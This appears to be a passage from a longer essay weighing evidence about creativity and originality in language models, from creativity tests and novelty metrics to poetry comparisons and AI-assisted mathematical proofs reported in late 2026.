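People taking the Torrance tests, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, come up with things like unusual uses of a common object or the consequences of an impossible event. For *The Originality of Machines* (2023), Erik Guzik, Christian Byrge and Christian Gilde gave the verbal test to GPT-4 in eight sessions and to 24 students. The company that scored the answers did not know that some came from a machine. GPT-4 ranked in the top 1 per cent for originality against a national sample of students.

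Testing one model in eight sessions is more like testing one person eight times than testing eight people. The test also counts an answer as original if few people give it, so a system trained on trillions of words can score well by recalling rare answers that someone else wrote.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse, Thölke and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026). They set several models against 100,000 people on a task that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Software turns the first seven valid words into vectors $v_1,\dots,v_7$ and averages the distance between them over all 21 pairs:

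$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

"Cat" and "dog" add little to the score because they appear in similar contexts, while "cat" and "treaty" add much more. GPT-4 scored above the average person, but on average the more creative half of the people outscored every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin.

A high score on this task is weak evidence of creativity, because a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well too. The models' lists also look less impressive together, because they repeat words in a way that a judge who saw only one list could not notice. One version of GPT-4 put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs.

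### How much models copy

A model could also write well by repeating its training text. Researchers usually check for this by counting how many of the short word sequences in a model's output appear in that text. The count is a flawed measure of creativity, because gibberish scores as highly original.

Vishakh Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty as the Frontier of Original and High-Quality Output*, combined the count with a rating of quality. If $o$ is the fraction of word sequences that never occur in the training text and $q$ is the quality on a scale from 0 to 1, then

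$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

A recitation of *Macbeth* scores 0 because its originality, $o$, is 0. Gibberish also scores 0, because its quality, $q$, is 0. A story with $o=0.8$ and $q=0.4$ scores about 0.53, and raising $q$ to 0.8 would raise the score to 0.8.

The researchers applied this measure to stories, poems and suggestions for using tools in unusual ways. Text from some base models was less novel than human writing on the internet. Larger models and models with post-training scored higher, mainly because the quality of their writing was higher. Prompting for originality had a much smaller effect and often made the text more original but worse, much as raising the temperature does.

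This measurement requires the training text, which the developers of the leading models don't publish. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) searched a large collection of web text instead. It measured how much of a text can't be pieced together from existing writing, and professional authors scored 66 per cent higher on average than models. Post-training lowered the models' scores by about 30 per cent. This is compatible with Padmakumar's result, because Lu's team measured only overlap, not quality. Post-training seems to make models write better while making their phrasing more conventional.

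Unusual phrasing is a poor guide to creativity. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim, Muresan and Chakrabarty had 26 expert writers judge thousands of expressions for creativity. The writers judged that about 91 per cent of the quarter with the rarest word sequences were not creative.

### Why different models write the same thing

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and gave a sample of them to dozens of models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all described time as either a river or a weaver. On other requests, models from different companies sometimes produced the same phrases.

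Jiang's team used the ordinary temperature setting of 1, so the low temperature that Lin partly blames for bland output can't be the explanation here. Training that favours generic phrasing remains a likely cause. If raters slightly prefer the river to any other metaphor, training on their rankings can make the model choose it nearly every time.

Sameness reduces how much a model's work adds to what already exists. It is weaker evidence about understanding, since pupils who all understand arithmetic will give the same answer to a sum. Sameness may also spread to people's work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers given story ideas by a model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but that resembled one another more. A writer could therefore gain from using a model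 even if readers as a whole ended up with less variety.

### Lay readers and experts

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers correctly identified who wrote a poem 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They tended to think the model's poems were the human ones. In a second experiment, readers rated the model's poems more highly than the poets'.

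Experts judge the work of language models differently from lay readers, and their verdict depends on how the model was trained. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked several chatbots and writers from leading creative writing programmes for passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors. A panel of 28 experts and 131 lay readers judged the passages blind. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that in the same experiment the experts preferred the human passage 82.7 per cent of the time when the chatbots had only a prompt to work from. Lay readers did not share that preference.

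After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages 62 per cent of the time. AI-detection software flagged only 3 per cent of these passages, compared with 97 per cent of the prompted ones. This is good evidence that the flat style of an ordinary chatbot comes from its training and that further training can remove it.

It is much weaker evidence of originality. The task was to imitate a writer's existing style, so the best possible result was an excellent pastiche. The passages were also only a few hundred words long, which is too short to test whether a writer can sustain a novel. The readers' preferences show that the passages had value for those readers, but they can't show whether the model understood what it wrote, because the readers saw only the text, and preferring one passage to another isn't a judgment about what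 it means.

### One poem by a poet and one by GPT-5

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025), a psychologist and poet, compares how he wrote a single poem with what OpenAI's GPT-5 did with the same prompt. The prompt came from a television series in which a dying prince says he must "search through the ashes of my mistakes for a few golden specks of happiness". Holyoak was 75, and his house had burned down two months earlier. He had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town for precious things, many of which the fire had destroyed.

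He decided within minutes to write a poem called "The Sifter", about searching a failing memory, but then made no progress for three months. He wanted to write in rhyme and metre, but such an orderly form seemed wrong for broken memories. During that time, he noticed sea grass swaying under the water off Sweden. It reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had once translated, and he realised that he could alternate formal stanzas with bare, unrhymed fragments. One of the fragments describes the first look he exchanged with his newborn son.

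GPT-5 began its poem after about 15 seconds and wrote it entirely in rhymed couplets, including "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." Both images come straight from the prompt, and the couplet adds little to them besides rhyme.

Holyoak showed the two poems, without saying who wrote which, to a senior poet and critic and to an award-winning young poet. Both correctly identified the model's poem. The young poet found it "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the senior poet called it a closed system of platitudes. Holyoak contrasts them with Porter and Machery's readers, who liked the simpler poems. He suggests that both groups assume the poem they like better is the human one, which leads experts to the right answer and lay readers to the wrong one.

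The two judges would both have been right one time in four by chance, so their guesses alone prove little. Their reasons deserve more weight, because anyone can check them against the poems. GPT-5 also had one attempt at a short request, whereas Holyoak had months to discard what didn't work. He accepts that better prompts, or further training on great poets, would improve the result. The case is therefore some evidence of what GPT-5 wrote when simply asked for a poem, but little evidence of the best that models can do.

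Holyoak thinks he could not have written "The Sifter" without growing old, holding his son and losing his house. This fits Kirsch's view that writers find new ways to use language by drawing on their experience. But Holyoak found the image of "last year's first snowflake", which stands for something lost beyond recovery, while looking in a rhyming dictionary for a rhyme for "rake". He points out that it never snows where he lives. The image didn't come from his experience, though his experience may have helped him recognise that it suited the poem.

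Holyoak also asked GPT-5 to interpret the poem "The Sifter", which had never been online. The model described the speaker's change from a builder into a sifter, the contrast between the two styles, and the hope the newborn brings at the end. Holyoak found nothing in the analysis to dispute. If understanding a poem is an ability, this analysis is better evidence that GPT-5 has it than the model's own verse is, since many good critics write bad poems.

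Holyoak's deeper objection to AI art would apply even if the model's poem had been better. He says a shoe is anything that protects a foot, but something is a footprint only if a foot made it. He thinks an excellent work of art is partly like a footprint, because it has to come from a person expressing something, so art by a model will always be a kind of fake. Blind tests can't count for or against this view, because they hide whether a person made the work. Holyoak doesn't extend the view to science, and says people would welcome a cure for cancer whoever or whatever found it.

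### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Much of the value of a work of mathematics doesn't depend on taste. A proof is either correct or not, and a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers match their expected frequency. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error is below about 1.1 million, and that for any larger number $x$ the error can never be much more than $\sqrt{x}$. Equivalently, certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, drawing on decades of work by other mathematicians. The company did not expect those techniques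 to lead to a full proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein compiled every file and ran a second, independently written checker on the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on. Neither check found an error.

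The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 about an easier problem. Stepanov wanted to limit how many solutions an equation can have in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 after reaching a certain prime. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, so there can be at most $D$ solutions. He then improved on this by making each zero count several times over, as the zero of $x^2$ at 0 counts twice. If there are $N$ solutions and each counts $m$ times, then

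$$N\times m\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le\frac{D}{m}$$

With $D=1{,}000$ and $m=10$, for example, there are at most 100 solutions instead of 1,000.

Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so it was hard to see what could correspond to $m$ in an argument about primes. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting that resembled Stepanov's. Ideas from a simpler case then led him and Claude to try imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations from another part of number theory. Each lift would act as one more repetition. Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$, which is a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this number to astound other mathematicians.

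The new idea is therefore an unexpected use of known tools. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both decades old, but joining them required seeing which feature of the old argument mattered and what could replace it. This is much closer to Harvey comparing the heart to a pump than to GPT-5 rhyming on a stock image. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". They still share the credit, because Alpöge chose the problem and brought Claude to the point where the suggestion made sense.

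The proof checker's approval shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that Claude understood the proof, since the checker would accept the same lines if they had been produced by chance. Claude's suggestion to tie the number of links in the chain to the size of the sum is better evidence of understanding, because it is hard to make without some grasp of how one depends on the other. But the evidence that Claude made the suggestion is one participant's account of a long collaboration, and no researcher has examined what was happening inside the network at the time.

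### Old techniques and a proof that VP ≠ VNP

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, and OpenAI followed with its own the same day. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with two rows they are

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad-bc,\qquad \operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad+bc$$

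A larger table has one product for every way of picking one entry from each row without using a column twice. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a standard method finds the determinant of a table with 100 rows in under a million steps. The best known methods for the permanent need around $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$.

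Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no good shortcut for the permanent exists. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof sets a minimum on the number of additions and multiplications. For some positive constant $c$ and all large tables, the minimum is at least

$$2^{\,c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}}=n^{\,c(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}$$

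A practical method would need only some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^3$. Here the exponent keeps growing with $n$, so the minimum number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$.

The proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to divide the problem into two cases. A rank argument, which compares how many independent pieces two objects contain, handles one case. Diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the 19th century, handles the other. It can construct a sequence of digits that is missing from a list by making the sequence differ from the first one listed in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". He adds that both proofs first use a highly nontrivial step that compresses or shortens something.

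Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that mathematicians had developed over many years for this sort of question. This is some evidence of spontaneity, in Kronfeldner's sense, because the systems did not simply continue a specialist approach from their training text. But Aaronson says that the two companies' proofs look similar from what he has understood so far. There may be only one natural route to the theorem, or models with similar training may tend to produce similar ideas about proofs as well as about time.

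### An exponent nobody expected, and new spheres

Multiplying two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns by the school method takes about $n^3$ steps. In 1969 Strassen found a way to do it in about $n^{2.81}$, and later researchers brought the exponent down to about 2.37. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026, and on 24 November it proved that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion steps by the school method and a billion by OpenAI's.

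Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident the exponent would be 2. He was surprised less by the actual number than by the proof that it was above 2, because he had never expected proving any such exponent to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in his field. This surprise is better evidence of originality than the surprise Turing felt when he had been careless about what a machine would do, because experts had thought hard about this problem for half a century and a number of them still expected the wrong answer.

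On 4 December OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct "exotic" spheres, shapes that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if the matching can have creases but not if it must be smooth. This gives mathematicians new objects to study as well as a theorem, whereas a proof that something is impossible gives them only the theorem.

### What mathematicians make of it

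Some of the clearest testimony about originality concerns a smaller result from earlier in 2026, when an amateur asked ChatGPT about a 60-year-old problem. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Its write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant before they could shorten it. Tao thinks the result has given mathematicians "a new way to think about large numbers", though he says its long-term significance is not yet clear.

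Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move with which AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol. The comparison fits the surprise, but Go players could study the move on the board that evening, whereas nobody can read the proof's 17 million lines. According to McBurnett, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

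People are working on that. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but as of 22 November it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the length of the original. If a pupil shortened a proof that much, a teacher would take it as a sign that the pupil knew which parts mattered. It is harder to tell whether Claude knew, because people took part and some of the cuts may have been routine tidying.

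The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in the sense that matters. They argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof. But it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, and it makes whether something is a proof depend on its readers. If Rubinstein's guide is finished next year, the same argument will, by their definition, become a proof without any change in its logic.

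Cohn (2026) writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that academic mathematics "is about understanding, not just about getting answers", and that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting results, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Both are talking about understanding in people. Whether people can follow a proof doesn't show whether the system that produced it understood it.

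### Whether agents can transform a field

Franceschelli and Musolesi argued in April 2026 that agents built on language models can reach combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. They distinguish three kinds of search. Interpolation means searching between the examples a system has seen, and extrapolation means searching beyond them in the same directions. What they call hyperpolation means leaving the space of those examples altogether, as someone who had only ever seen flat drawings would if they thought of a solid. In their view, an agent can't do this because a language model chooses each of its actions and designs any tools it makes, and such a model picks what is likely given what people have already written.

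Franceschelli and Musolesi address a strong counterexample. GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in a series of simpler expressions, and another version of the model proved it. They classify this as extrapolation, saying that models can prove new theorems from established premises but can't form original premises from experience. They quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

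The results of November and December fit that part of their description. The systems answered questions that Riemann, Valiant and other people had posed. None of these results transformed mathematics, if that means asking a question that nobody could have asked before.

Their claim that agents *cannot* do it is much harder to defend. They say that models remain subject to human limits because they learn from human language, but people invented non-Euclidean geometry within those limits. They also make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from human patterns. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct proofs, however strange, could do that. A chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts does not look like the most likely continuation of anything in the literature.

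It is also too early to say what the new proofs will change. Kekulé's ring counts as transformational largely because of the chemistry that followed from it, and Boden conceded that someone has to judge how deep a change goes. If number theorists come to use long chains of theta lifts routinely, the proof may look like the start of a new way of working, but if they find a short proof without them, the current one will look like remarkable exploration. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem, and that people will probably recognise it only when agents do something like starting an unprecedented artistic style.

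Language models look less capable in everyday research than the famous theorems suggest. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which counts against their creativity on any account that, like Gaut's, requires a creator to be able to evaluate the work.

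GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in that study. In the same month, three computer scientists used the same model to develop a faster way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI"; they then checked and simplified the result.

The difference is probably due to the tasks. A model looking for a proof can try thousands of ideas because there is a definite way to check each one, and people have already decided that the question is worth answering. A model has no comparable test for which of its findings are interesting, or for whether a metaphor about time is better than comparing it to a river. It has to rely on its own judgement, which has so far been much less impressive than its proofs.
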